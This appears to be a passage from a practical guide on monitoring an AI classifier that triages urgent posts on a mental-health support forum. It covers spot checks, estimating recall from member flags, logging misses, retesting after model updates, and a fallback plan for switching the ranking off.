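Ten green posts a day add up to about 300 a month, enough to repeat the random check that the forum ran before launch. The software should hide the labels until the moderator has judged each post. Mixing in two or three old posts that the team knows were urgent, and giving the answer afterwards, applies Epping's finding about feedback and shows whether the moderator still notices urgent posts. The old posts add to the distressing reading, so moderators should take turns.

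Members' flags, which ReachOut's tool added to the moderators' list, can also give a rough estimate of recall. If members flag 20 posts that turn out to be urgent, and the classifier had already listed 15 of them, its estimated recall is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51% to 91%. The true figure is probably lower, because members tend to notice the obvious cases that a classifier also catches. The estimate fails if members can see the labels, or if the forum counts only the flags that added a new post to the list.

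The log should record, for each missed post, the classifier's version and score, the likely cause, how somebody found the post and how long its author had waited. If nearly all the misses come from members' flags and none from the daily batch, the moderators may be overlooking urgent posts as well. Access to the log should be restricted because it lists the forum's most vulnerable members.

The forum should also retest a commercial model whenever the supplier updates it, so it should ask for a fixed version and find out when that version will expire. Before switching to a new version, the forum can run both versions for a week and have someone read the posts on which they disagree. At 679 posts a week, a 5% disagreement rate would mean reading 34 posts.

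Switching the ranking off is not always the safest response to a miss. Any ranking better than chance shortens the average wait for urgent posts, and turning it off helps only if moderators then read what they had been skipping. The forum should write down what to do before it needs to decide:

- **More than one urgent post turns up in the last 1,000 randomly chosen green posts.** Keep the ranking, but have moderators read every green post until reviewers find the cause. If there is no time for that, extend the list to include the green posts with the highest scores.
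- **The classifier is down or has left posts without a label.** Put the unlabelled posts at the top of the list, because moderators may take a missing label to mean that nothing is wrong.
- **Somebody has changed the model or prompt without a retest.** Return to the previous version. If that is impossible, switch the ranking off.
- **False alarms fill the list faster than moderators can read it.** Raise the threshold if a retest shows that recall holds up. Otherwise, switch the ranking off until the developers have fixed it.

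Any moderator on shift should be able to switch the ranking off, but the people who approved the launch decide when to turn it back on. While it is off, moderators work from a list of unanswered posts, oldest first. They can practise this once a month on a quiet shift, when ranking saves only a few minutes, so they stay used to finding urgent posts themselves.
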